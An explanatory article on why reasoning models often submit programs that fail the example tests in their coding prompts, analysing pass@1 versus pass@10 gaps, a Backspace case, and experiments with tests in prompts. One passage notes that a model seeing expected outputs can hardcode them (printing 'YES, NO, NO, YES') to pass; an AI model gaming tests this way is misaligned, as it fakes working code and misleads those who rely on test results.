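# Why reasoning models under-use test cases supplied in a coding prompt and submit solutions that fail them

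## What does it mean to fail a test that was in the prompt?

A language model that writes code usually receives a written description of what the program should do, followed by a few worked examples, each an input with its correct output. Anyone who has the finished program can check it against those examples. Yet reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer, submit many programs that give wrong output on the examples in their prompt. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* that roughly a fifth to more than half of single submissions failed this way, depending on the model and the set of problems. When the same models wrote ten programs for a problem instead of one, at least one of the ten passed the examples far more often.

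### A contest problem and its tests

Most of the evidence comes from competitive programming. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) describes the usual format. Contestants have about three hours for five to ten problems, and a server runs each submission on hidden tests. The problem statement explains the task in prose, specifies the input and output formats, sets limits on input size, running time and memory, and contains the examples.

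These examples are the public tests, and there are usually between one and four per problem, according to Maimon and colleagues. The tests on the server are the private tests, and there are many more of them. CodeContests, a collection of problems that Li and colleagues released, has 165 problems in its test portion. On average, each has 1.7 public tests, 9.4 hidden tests from the original contest, and 192.7 more that Li and colleagues generated by altering existing inputs. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025), a newer collection built from contests held since May 2023, has over 18 tests per problem on average.

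*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason to keep private tests separate from the tests in the prompt: a model that sees the expected outputs can copy them into its answer. If an example expects YES, NO, NO, YES, a program that ignores its input and prints those four words will pass. Private tests also cover cases that small examples leave out, such as unusual inputs and inputs large enough to expose a slow method.

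A program counts as correct only if it gives the right output on every test within the time and memory limits, and a single wrong line of output is enough to fail. Some problems accept several valid answers but the grader compares against only one, so a valid program can fail. Li and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the validation problems in CodeContests are of this kind. Jain and colleagues tried to filter such problems out of LiveCodeBench.

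Human contestants rarely submit a program without testing it, because a wrong submission incurs a penalty. They run it on the examples, correct it and run it again, often many times. In the standard evaluation of a language model, the model reads the statement, writes its reasoning and submits one program, with no means of running it. To check the program against an example, it has to work out in text what the program would print, which is known as execution simulation.

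### The Backspace problem

Maimon and colleagues print an abbreviated record of one of their trained models working on Backspace, a medium-difficulty problem from the contest site Codeforces. The problem gives two strings of lowercase letters, s and t. Someone types s from left to right but may press the Backspace key in place of any letter. Backspace deletes the last letter on the screen, or does nothing if the screen is empty. The task is to decide whether the typist can end up with t.

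The public test puts four pairs of strings into a single input. In the first pair, s is "ababa" and t is "ba", and the correct answer is YES. Li and colleagues explain that the typist can press Backspace in place of the first and fourth letters. The first Backspace has no effect because the screen is empty. The next two letters produce "ba", the second Backspace cuts this to "b", and the final letter restores "ba".

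The model had this example in its prompt. It reasoned at length and wrote a program whose core, with the variables renamed and the input handling left out, is as follows:

```python
screens = {""}                     # strings that may be on the screen
for letter in s:
    updated = set()
    for text in screens:
        updated.add(text + letter) # type the letter
        if text != "":
            updated.add(text[:-1]) # press Backspace instead
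    screens = updated
print("YES" if t in screens else "NO")
```

The program takes a reasonable approach, keeping a set of all the strings that could be on the screen and updating it after each keystroke. The mistake is the condition `if text != ""`, which forbids Backspace on an empty screen, where the rules allow it with no effect. The table traces both versions on "ababa".

| Letter of s | Strings the program keeps | Strings the rules allow |
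|---|---|---|
| a | a | a, (empty) |
| b | ab, (empty) | ab, b, (empty) |
| a | aba, a | aba, ba, a, (empty) |
| b | abab, ab, (empty) | abab, bab, ab, b, (empty) |
| a | ababa, aba, a | ababa, baba, aba, ba, a, (empty) |

At the end the program holds "ababa", "aba" and "a". Since "ba" is not among them, it prints NO where the example has YES. The program had to fail this example because each keystroke in it adds or removes one letter. After five keystrokes the number of letters on the screen must be odd, and "ba" has two. Only the Backspace that does nothing can make the number even.

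The program breaks a rule that the prompt conveys in three ways. The problem statement gives the rule in a sentence, then illustrates it with "abcbd", which becomes "bd" after two presses of Backspace, the first of which deletes nothing. The public test also depends on the rule. The model could trace the program correctly. When a separate prompt asked it to simulate the program on the example, it arrived at NO and went on to repair the code.

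### Reasoning models and how they learn

A reasoning model's response consists of its working and a final answer, and only the final answer goes to the grader. The working can be very long. *CWM* (2025), the report on an open-weight model that Meta trained on records of program execution, gives a limit of about 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a response to a contest problem during training. Some of that space is supposed to be used for checking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model whose responses grew longer during training and came to include verification, reflection and attempts at other approaches, although nobody had explicitly taught it these habits. Over the same period, its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

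The method behind such results is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model produces responses, an automatic check gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-scoring responses more likely. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, call it the standard approach for improving reasoning in language models, and all major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning for this purpose, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. In the simplest case the reward is 1 if the response matches a known answer and 0 if it does not. Two correct programs may look nothing alike, so for code the check consists of running the program on tests. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each question and compared the reward of each with the average of its group:

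advantage of response i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When CWM trained on contest problems, it had one attempt at each. The reward was +1 if the response finished its reasoning properly, contained exactly one block of code and passed all the tests within the limits, and −1 otherwise.

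This reward depends only on the result. DeepSeek placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning, so a model that traces an example carefully gains by it only if the final program improves. The reward is also all or nothing. In the version that Gehring and colleagues use, a program earns +1 if it passes every public and private test and −1 if it fails any of them, so failing the example in the prompt is penalized exactly as much as failing an obscure private test. Test suites sometimes accept wrong programs, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) stresses, but a program that fails a test in the suite is still penalized.

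### One attempt and several

A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different programs. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. Pass@1 is the chance that a single submission passes.

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k programs for each problem and see whether any of them passes, but the result varies a good deal from one draw to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed a steadier estimate. Draw a larger number n of programs, count the number c that pass, and work out how often a random choice of k from the n would contain at least one of the c:

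pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and the fraction is the probability that all k chosen programs fail. A benchmark's score is the average of this value over its problems.

Suppose a model writes 20 programs for a problem and 5 of them pass. For k = 1, the fraction of choices that contain only failures is 15/20, so pass@1 is 25%. For k = 10, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten programs, and 3,003 of them contain only failures. That is about 1.6%, so pass@10 is about 98%. Putting the measured 25% into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives about 94%. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased, with results that are too low on average over repeated draws.

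The formula works for both public and private tests, but the results mean different things in practice. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is the score of someone who always picks the best of the k programs because they know the tests in advance. No contestant knows the private tests, but every contestant knows the public ones because the problem statement includes their correct outputs. Anybody could therefore reach a public pass@10 of 98% by running ten programs on the examples and keeping one that passes.

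### Description and check

An example in a prompt can serve as part of the task description. It shows the format of the input and the answer, and it can settle the meaning of an ambiguous sentence. Computer scientists have long specified programs by examples alone, and Li and colleagues note that finding a program that passes the public tests is a version of that problem and is not trivial. About 99% of the programs that AlphaCode sampled failed the public tests, and for around a tenth of the problems none passed. AlphaCode predates reasoning models, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems, but they do show that a model can be given the examples and still write programs that fail them.

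The same example can also be used to check a finished program, by running or simulating it on the example's input and comparing its output with the expected one. If only one output is valid, a mismatch proves the program wrong, but a program that matches could still fail the private tests.

Programmers often want a test both to describe what the code should do and to check that it does it. In test-driven development, which Chen and colleagues cite as a reason for grading models by tests, developers turn the requirements into tests before they write any code, then count the work as done when the code passes. A model that cannot run code can do one without the other. It uses the Backspace example as a description when it reads the example before writing the program, and as a check when it traces "ababa" through the finished loop and compares NO with YES. A model can read the example well and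 still make a mistake in the code that only the check would reveal. It can also pass the example without checking it, if the program is right.

These failures are puzzling because checking a program against the public tests seems easy and well rewarded. The prompt gives the model the correct output, and the model has room for tens of thousands of tokens of working. Its training penalised every program that failed a test. Its results over several attempts show that it can often write a program that passes, yet the one it submits frequently fails. The public pass rate, the share of submitted programs that pass all the public tests, does not show why. The faulty Backspace program would have counted as the same failure whether the model had never traced "ababa" through it, had traced it and made a mistake, or had seen the wrong answer and found nothing better to submit.

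## How often do reasoning models fail the given examples, and what does the gap show?

The most complete set of public pass rates comes from Maimon and colleagues. To find out how much a model could gain by choosing among several of its own programs, they measured public pass@1 and public pass@10 on two sets of contest problems. DMC contains the 282 problems in the validation and test portions of CodeContests. LCB-IO contains 287 LiveCodeBench problems in which a program reads its input as text and prints its answer.

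Maimon and colleagues tested four models. Two of them, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, are open-weight reasoning models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with about 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained the other two themselves, starting from an older 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model and the base version of CWM. These two are labeled "RL" because they were trained with reinforcement learning, on about 12,200 training problems from CodeContests.

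### Public pass rates of four models

| Set and measure | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B RL | CWM RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMC, public pass@1 | 42.5% | 56.3% | 55.1% | 73.4% |
| DMC, public pass@10 | 65.4% | 79.0% | 76.5% | 87.6% |
| LCB-IO, public pass@1 | 64.4% | 72.3% | 68.0% | 81.7% |
| LCB-IO, public pass@10 | 80.9% | 88.8% | 84.7% | 90.6% |

On DMC, 43.7% of Qwen3-32B's single attempts failed at least one public test. The failure rate ranges from 18.3% for CWM RL on LCB-IO to 57.5% for Qwen3-4B on DMC. Every model does better with ten attempts on both sets, but for some problems none of the ten programs passes the examples.

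Further training on contest problems raises the public pass rate. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the rate was 60.8% on DMC for the released version of CWM and 74.7% for CWM RL. On LCB-IO, the rates were 71.4% and 82.9%. The CWM RL figures are slightly higher than those in the table above, so a difference of about a point between models means little. Training may also explain why Qwen2.5-7B RL nearly matches the much larger Qwen3-32B on DMC. The smaller model's training problems came from the same collection as DMC, and the team chose which version to test by its score on the collection's validation portion, which is part of DMC.

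Most of Qwen3-32B's wrong programs failed an example in the prompt. The model solved 44.7% of DMC in one attempt when the grading included the private tests, so 55.3% of its submissions were wrong. Since 43.7% of its submissions failed a public test, which the model could have checked, about 79% of the wrong ones did so. The same calculation gives 67% for Qwen3-32B on LCB-IO. For CWM RL, it gives 65% on DMC and 44% on LCB-IO.

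Language models were failing the given examples before reasoning models appeared. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, submitted GPT-4's programs to Codeforces for problems published between 2010 and 2023. The most common error message was "Wrong answer on test 1", which made up about 70% of the errors on average. Test 1 on Codeforces is nearly always the example from the problem statement or a test that includes it. The proportion of these errors was higher for problems from 2021 to 2023, most of which appeared after GPT-4's training data ended. Huang and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 had trouble understanding the problem's requirements or producing a correct solution from the example.

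### o3-mini against human contestants

Judging whether human programmers would do better than a model requires comparing their failures, as *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does. The benchmark has 584 problems from Codeforces and from university and school olympiads, collected during the contests, before solutions were online. Medalists from international programming competitions reviewed 125 failed submissions by OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini and 125 by human contestants with a similar rating. (An appendix names the model as o3-mini-high, which is o3-mini with a higher reasoning-effort setting.) The researchers chose o3-mini because its output was the most readable.

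For each submission, the annotators recorded the judge's verdict and the root cause of the failure, separating mistakes in the idea from mistakes in the code. They also labeled a submission "Fails Sample" if it failed the examples in the problem statement. o3-mini had 45 more submissions with this label than the humans did.

The paper's text gives only this difference, not the two counts, but it implies that at least 45 of o3-mini's 125 failed submissions (36%) failed an example, and at most 80 of the failed human submissions did. That 36% minimum is well below the shares for Qwen3-32B and CWM RL, but o3-mini's true share could be anywhere above it.

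The other labels show that o3-mini made 34 more errors than the humans in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in the logic of the implementation. Humans made all the mistakes in input and output format, so careless formatting does not explain why o3-mini failed more examples. Its programs usually ran but printed the wrong answer because the method was wrong.

The surplus is weaker evidence about reasoning than it first appears, because the humans could run their programs before submitting them and o3-mini could not. Contestants who run the examples discard programs that fail them, so most of their rejected submissions had passed the examples. Zheng and colleagues point this out, and expect models with access to a terminal to fail the examples far less often. The number 45 therefore combines the effects of having no compiler and of using the examples badly. Separating the two would require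 a comparison with human contestants who have to check their programs by hand.

Interactive problems, in which the program exchanges messages with a judging program instead of reading a fixed input, may also have added to the surplus. Most of o3-mini's attempts at them failed because the program stopped responding, and a program that stalls this way would probably stall on the example as well. Only 21 of the 584 problems are interactive, but the paper describes the number of these failures by o3-mini as a notable outlier.

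Also, the prompt reminded the model about the time and memory limits and did not ask it to check the examples.

### What the gap between one attempt and ten counts

Maimon and colleagues compare a model's public pass rate on a single attempt with its own rate over ten attempts, under the same conditions and without tools, so their results don't depend on a comparison with humans.

Take ten attempts at one problem and look at the first. If all ten fail, the first one has failed too. The remaining cases in which the first attempt fails are those where at least one of the other nine passes:

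P(first fails) − P(all ten fail) = P(first fails, and at least one of the other nine passes)

For Qwen3-32B on DMC, the left-hand side is 43.7 − 21.0 = 22.7 points, which is also the difference between its public pass@10 and pass@1. With one attempt at each of the 282 problems, the model would fail about 123. Nine more attempts at each of those would produce a passing program for about 64 (52%) but not for the other 59.

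| Model and set | One attempt fails | All ten fail | Fails, but one of nine others passes | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, DMC | 57.5% | 34.6% | 22.9% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B, DMC | 43.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B RL, DMC | 44.9% | 23.5% | 21.4% | 48% |
| CWM RL, DMC | 26.6% | 12.4% | 14.2% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, LCB-IO | 35.6% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B, LCB-IO | 27.7% | 11.2% | 16.5% | 60% |
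| Qwen2.5-7B RL, LCB-IO | 32.0% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 52% |
| CWM RL, LCB-IO | 18.3% | 9.4% | 8.9% | 49% |

The share ranges from 40% to 60% and does not rise or fall steadily with model strength. CWM RL has by far the smallest gap on LCB-IO, at 8.9 points, but it also has the fewest failures. In about half of those failures, at least one of nine other programs still passed.

These figures also show a limit to what selection can achieve. For Qwen3-32B on DMC, choosing among ten programs by running them on the examples would lower the failure rate by 22.7 percentage points, to 21.0%.

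### Why the failures cluster

The failures must be concentrated on certain problems, because the measured public pass@10 is 79.0%. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 56.3% chance of passing, the chance of ten failures in a row would be 0.437^10, or about 0.03%, and public pass@10 would be about 99.97%.

How much a problem adds to the gap depends on the chance p that one attempt passes. The contribution is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^10:

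| Chance that one attempt passes | Chance that at least one of ten passes | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 5% | 40.1% | 35.1 points |
| 20% | 89.3% | 69.3 points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 49.9 points |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 10.0 points |
| 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The gap comes from problems that a model solves on some tries but not others, and it is largest where the model succeeds about once in four or five tries. Problems that the model never solves add nothing to the gap, as the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro show. When Zheng and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini up to ten attempts at each problem, its equivalent contest rating at the medium reasoning setting rose from 1793 to 2334, but its pass rate on the hard tier stayed at 0%.

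The measured rates of 56.3% and 79.0% don't determine exactly how the chances of passing are spread across problems. Qwen3-32B would produce both rates if it had no chance on 21% of the DMC problems and a 71.3% chance per attempt on each of the rest. A beta distribution, a standard smooth curve for quantities between 0 and 1, fits the rates equally well with parameters of 0.31 and 0.24. It gives about half of the problems a chance below 5% or above 95%. With a hundred attempts, the public pass rate would still be 79% under the first distribution but would reach about 90% under the second.

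Ten failures in a row do not prove that a model can't solve a problem, because ten or twenty attempts are too few to tell a success rate of zero from a rate of one in a hundred. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tests methods for estimating pass@k curves on records of 10,000 attempts per prompt, some of them from CodeContests. One of its statistical models treats some problems as having a success rate of zero and the rest as having rates spread over a continuous range.

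Results by difficulty confirm that failures are concentrated on hard problems, at least when the grading uses all the tests. In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 83 problems from university contests and course examinations, which they sorted into thirds by the share of human teams that had solved them. GPT-5 solved 92.3% of the easiest third, 75.0% of the middle third and 37.9% of the hardest. That comes to 27 failures, 18 of them in the hardest third. When GPT-5 was also given an expert's explanation of how to solve each problem, its score on the hardest third rose to 62.1%. Many of its failures there came from not finding the right method, so choosing more carefully between wrong programs would not have fixed them.

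### From the gap to under-use

Both papers interpret the failures as a sign that models under-use the information they are given. Maimon and colleagues note that the models can generate programs that pass the public tests but often submit ones that do not, even though the tests are in the question. They write that this suggests standard reasoning approaches "under-utilise such test information". Zheng and colleagues take o3-mini's failures on the sample tests as a sign of "incomplete utilization of given information". Neither group claims to have proved this, and each spends only a sentence or two on it in a study about something else.

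The gap between pass@1 and pass@10 on the public examples does not by itself show that models under-use them, because any process whose attempts vary will produce such a gap. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads in one toss and a 99.9% chance of landing heads at least once in ten, even though it has no information to use. A model that never looked at the examples and a model that studied them closely but made random slips could have the same public pass@1 and pass@10.

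The size of the gap also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into each token the model writes. Maimon and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for the Qwen models, after finding that at 0.6 many responses went into loops and never finished. At a temperature near zero, a model writes almost the same program every time, so ten attempts are little more likely to succeed than one. The gap then nearly disappears, even though the model may treat the examples the same way.

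A gap of about the same size appears when the grading covers all the tests, most of which the model never sees:

| Model and set | Gap on public tests | Gap on all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, DMC | 22.7 points | 21.3 points |
| Qwen3-32B, LCB-IO | 16.5 points | 13.6 points |
| CWM RL, DMC | 14.2 points | 15.2 points |
| CWM RL, LCB-IO | 8.9 points | 8.2 points |

The two gaps overlap because a program must pass the public tests to pass all of them. The right-hand column is not evidence that Qwen3-32B under-uses the private tests, because the model has no access to them. The gap on the public tests is evidence of under-use only if the prompt contains everything needed to reject a program that fails them.

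The given examples and the model's own code together determine whether the program passes those examples, and the model usually has both. *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* (2026) notes that in LiveCodeBench the examples appear in the problem specification, often with an explanation, and again as public tests that the program can be run against.

Given that premise, the single-attempt failure rate is the main evidence, because the model had the information to reject every program that prints a wrong answer on an example, whatever nine other attempts might have produced. On DMC this would apply to nearly all of the 43.7% of Qwen3-32B's submissions that failed. The results over ten attempts also show that in about half of those cases, rejecting the program and starting again up to nine times would have led to one that passed.

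If a problem has several valid answers, a model can fail a supplied example without having under-used it. The model could check its program, see a different but equally valid output and reasonably submit it, and the grader would record a failure. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, ran the solutions listed as correct in CodeContests against the collection's own tests. Of the 122 test problems with Python solutions, 35 had at least one "correct" solution that failed. Some of these failures come from problems with several valid answers, and others from malformed private tests, which do not affect the public pass rate. Problems with several valid answers also widen the gap, because one of ten varied attempts may print the expected answer. Both effects should be smaller in the LCB-IO figures than in the DMC figures because of LiveCodeBench's filtering.

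Responses that never reach a final program are another exception, because they count as failures in the public pass rate but leave the model no program to check. The paper does not make clear how many there were in the tests of the four models. It mentions unfinished responses only as a reason for its choice of temperature.

A larger difficulty is that a model with the examples may still be unable to act on them, because it must trace its program correctly in text and then find a better one. Trying many solutions also takes many tokens. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, o3-mini wrote about 18,000 tokens per problem on average. Ten attempts of that length would take about 180,000 tokens, too many for a single response within the 131,072-token context that Maimon and colleagues allowed CWM. It would therefore be unfair to blame the whole gap on a failure to use the examples.

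Asking for one more attempt is more reasonable and would recover a good part of the gap. For Qwen3-32B on DMC, a second attempt would add about 16 of the 22.7 points if the problems divide into impossible ones and easier ones as described above, and about 9 points under the smooth spread. Both figures are estimates, but a single retry would often take an acceptable amount of compute.

The gap can also understate the problem. If a model misreads a rule in the same way ten times, all ten programs fail and the gap doesn't include the failure, even though checking the example might have exposed the misreading and led the model to correct it. In the Backspace problem, the trained model corrected its misreading after it saw the wrong output. So selecting among ten attempts can't recover the 21.0 points that Qwen3-32B still loses, but repairing the programs might.

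The gap could therefore overstate or understate the harm done by under-use. Some of the failures inside it may come from tracing errors or a lack of space, and some of those outside it may come from ignoring the examples. Huang and colleagues' explanation for GPT-4, that it did not understand what the problem required, also fits the newer models' public pass rates. Telling these explanations apart requires experiments that change the examples in the prompt, or a close reading of what the models write about those examples.

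### The best models of 2026

The models in these studies are far weaker than the best of late 2026. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 100% on Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a ranking based on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics. Vals AI also tested models on LiveCodeBench, the collection by Jain and colleagues, until scores became too high to be informative. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 finished first with 90.52%, compared with 71.48% for o3-mini and 70.62% for a 235-billion-parameter relative of Qwen3-32B.

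No developer or benchmark appears to have published a 2026 frontier model's pass rate on the public examples. Most report only the share of problems solved on the full set of tests. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) describes a test close to the right conditions, in which the prompt contained only the problem statement and a request for C++, and the model had no tools. Seed 2.0 Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, solved 73.02% of the problems from five university contests in late 2025 when it had eight attempts at each. In *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026), models from four leading companies solved between 50% and 77% of 150 hard problems from CodeContests, though these figures are rough because some runs were interrupted. Neither work reports how many of the failed programs failed an example.

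In *ICPC-Eval*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran each program on the given examples before the hidden tests so that they could return any mismatch to the model. They reported how many problems were solved within five rounds, but not how many programs failed the examples. Collecting that number would take little effort, since they already ran the examples.

Overall scores set a rough ceiling on how often a model fails the given examples. A program that fails an example is almost always wrong, so on LiveCodeBench no more than about 9.5% of Claude Fable 5.1's submissions can have failed one. Qwen3-32B failed an example in 27.7% of its attempts on LCB-IO, which draws on part of the same collection. The best models must therefore submit far fewer programs that fail the examples than Qwen3-32B does. They do not necessarily make better use of the examples, because a model that writes correct programs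 more often will fail fewer examples even if it never checks one.

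## Do examples in the prompt change what models write?

Models usually write better programs when they can see tests, but many of those programs still fail the tests in the prompt. Researchers measure the effect by removing tests from a prompt, or adding them to one that had none, and comparing how many programs pass. Neither change would affect the pass rate if models ignored the tests, so models make some use of them. They don't use them fully, because then they would seldom submit a program that contradicts a test they can see.

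### Adding tests to the prompt

Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, varied the tests in the prompt on 148 tasks from the hard portion of BigCodeBench, a collection of practical Python problems. A typical task requires a program to combine functions from several software libraries. Each task has a short written request and unit tests, about six on average, that run the program and compare its result with the correct one.

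The team tested GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, and four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Each model wrote five programs per task for each of five prompts. The first prompt contained only the request. The second added all the tests and a statement that they would be used to evaluate the code. The third added the same tests with the instruction "You must NOT use them to write your code". The last two prompts repeated the second and third with only about half of the tests, usually two or three, but the grading always used the full set.

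| Pass@1 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Phi-4 | OpenCoder | Ministral | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 24.3% | 23.6% | 17.6% | 15.5% | 24.4% |
| All tests | 50.7% | 54.7% | 37.8% | 37.2% | 49.2% |
| All tests, with the order not to use them | 50.0% | 56.8% | 38.5% | 37.8% | 52.4% |
| Half the tests | 41.2% | 42.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 39.5% |
| Half the tests, with the order not to use them | 40.5% | 39.9% | 31.1% | 27.0% | 37.8% |

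The models clearly used the tests they were given. When the prompt contained all the tests, pass@1 more than doubled for every model, rising from a range of 15.5% to 24.4% to a range of 37.2% to 54.7%.

Telling models not to use the tests changed pass@1 by at most 3.2 points in either direction. On 148 tasks, that is about five tasks, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The instruction did change the code some models wrote. With all the tests in view, Ministral's programs differed from its no-test programs by about 41 added or removed lines on average. The instruction cut this to about 18, but Ministral's pass rate barely changed. Ben Sghaier and colleagues mainly studied whether models obey such an instruction, but their result also shows that tests can shape a program even when the prompt doesn't tell the model to use them.

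Showing the models half of the tests produced 60% to 64% of the gain from showing them all. The hidden half still counted in the grading, so the models must have learned things from the visible tests that also applied to the hidden ones.

An earlier experiment found that a single test can provide most of the benefit. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation*, collected coding questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and gave them to a version of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. On the 439 English questions, pass@1 was 47.2% with no test in the prompt, 63.4% with one and 64.8% with all of them. The gain from adding the remaining tests was small partly because the questions averaged fewer than two tests each. On the 90 Spanish questions, pass@1 fell from 63.9% with one test to 59.9% with all of them.

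### What the models took from the tests

Ben Sghaier and colleagues read the code for more than 30 tasks in which the prompts had led to very different results, to see how the tests had changed the programs. Most often, the models had used the tests to settle something that the request left open. One request was for a program to extract data from "a given URL or local file". Without the tests, every model wrote code that expected a local file as an ordinary path, such as /home/user/data. The tests used a web-style address beginning with file://, and models given the tests wrote code for that form. In another task, the models copied the exact wording of an error message that the tests required.

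In these cases the tests served as part of the description, and a model could benefit just by reading them. The benefit is probably larger here than in programming contests. Ben Sghaier and colleagues point out that BigCodeBench's tests are often more precise and restrictive than its written requests, so a model without them has to guess at some requirements. A contest statement normally gives the rules and the input format in prose, so an example adds less.

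Including tests in the prompt sometimes made a model's program worse. One task was to write a program that processes a dictionary of countries and raises an error if the data is missing. OpenCoder solved it when shown half of the tests but failed when shown all of them. The failing program replaced missing data with an empty dictionary, so it never raised the error. One of the additional tests contained an empty dictionary of the same form, and the researchers concluded that the model had copied it into its code. Tracing the program on an input with missing data would have exposed the mistake. Qwen2.5-Coder made a similar error in another task by imitating the way a test used Python's zip function.

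Losses like these were much less common than gains. The 148 tasks have 854 tests in total. When the prompt included all the tests, each model's programs passed 213 to 230 tests that the programs it wrote without seeing tests had failed, and failed 32 to 49 that those programs had passed. Some of these changes would happen between any two sets of sampled programs, but the newly failed tests were all in the prompt.

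### Failures with every test in view

When the prompt contains all the grading tests, there are no private tests, and pass@1 is the same as the public pass rate. Between 45.3% and 62.8% of single attempts therefore failed at least one test that the model had been given. The results over five attempts show how many of those failures another try could have avoided:

| Model | Pass@1, all tests shown | Pass@5, all tests shown | Share of failures where one of four other attempts passes, no tests shown | The same share, all tests shown |
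|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 50.7% | 66.2% | 12% | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 54.7% | 70.3% | 18% | 34% |
| OpenCoder | 37.8% | 57.4% | 21% | 32% |
| Ministral | 37.2% | 61.5% | 16% | 39% |
| GPT-5 nano | 49.2% | 65.5% | 16% | 32% |

The last two columns are calculated as they were for Qwen3-32B earlier, by subtracting pass@1 from pass@5 and dividing by the share of single attempts that fail. Without tests in the prompt, 12% to 21% of failures were on tasks that the model solved in at least one of four other attempts. With all the tests in the prompt, the share was 31% to 39%.

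With the tests in the prompt, the model solved many tasks that it had never solved in five attempts without them, some reliably and others only part of the time. Checking programs against those tests would help most on the tasks it solves only part of the time, because the model can write a passing program and the prompt contains the tests needed to recognize it.

Codex shows the same pattern on the English Stack Overflow questions. With all the tests in the prompt, its pass@1 was 64.8% and its pass@10 was 89.8%. When one attempt failed, at least one of nine others passed about 71% of the time, compared with 49% when the prompt had no tests.

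Some of the remaining failures are weak evidence of how well models use tests. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found a few BigCodeBench tasks with faulty tests or incorrect reference solutions. All five models failed certain other tasks, such as building a web server, under every prompt. Checking a BigCodeBench program without running it can also be harder than tracing a short contest example, since the model may have to work out what several libraries would return.

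### One example as a hint and as a filter

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *CODET*, a study of how to choose among a model's programs, that examples did not always help on the first attempt. They tested three Codex models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems whose descriptions normally include examples. Compared with prompts without the examples, prompts with them changed pass@1 by −1.8, −4.2 and +0.6 points, but raised pass@10 and pass@100. For the model that lost 4.2 points on pass@1, pass@10 rose from 60.6% to 63.0% and pass@100 from 84.1% to 87.2%.

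The team took this as a sign that Codex had not fully understood the examples. The evidence is thin. A change of 4.2 points is seven problems out of 164, and the team measured pass@1 at a temperature of zero but the other two scores at 0.8. The temperature difference could account for part of the contrast between one attempt and many.

A second experiment in the same work compares two uses of a single example on problems from CodeContests and APPS, a collection with three levels of difficulty. The team first measured pass@1 with no example in the prompt, then added one as a hint about the format. Finally, they kept that prompt, sampled many programs, ran them on the example and discarded those that failed.

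| Problem set | No example | One example in the prompt | Same prompt, submission chosen from programs that pass the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory | 27.2% | 29.3% | 43.6% |
| APPS, interview | 5.1% | 6.4% | 13.3% |
| APPS, competition | 1.8% | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| CodeContests | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.9% |

On the introductory problems, including the example in the prompt added 2.1 points, and using it to filter generated programs added another 14.3. The model left most of the example's value unused when it only read it. The two gains are not directly comparable, because the filtering step ran the programs to decide which to keep and had 50 to choose from on APPS and 1,000 on CodeContests. A model that writes a single program has no other candidates to choose from and no execution results to guide the choice.

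The hint helped far less here than the tests did on BigCodeBench or the Stack Overflow questions, which is consistent with examples helping most when the written request is incomplete. But the studies used different models and supplied different numbers of tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Taking the tests away from a reasoning model

Codex and most of the models in the BigCodeBench experiment are not reasoning models. Maimon and colleagues ran a similar test on a reasoning model, a version of CWM that they had trained both to solve contest problems and to predict what programs print. When they removed the public tests from the problem statements during both training and evaluation, the model solved notably fewer problems. It recovered much of the loss when it simulated its programs on the missing tests and submitted the one that appeared to pass the most.

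The first result shows that the reasoning model normally benefits from having the tests in its prompt. The second shows that a model can get much of that benefit from tests supplied only after it has written its programs. Even with the usual prompts, which include the tests, the same kind of selection improved accuracy by about 2 to 8 points over a single submission. It could not have helped if the models had already used the tests to reject every faulty program.

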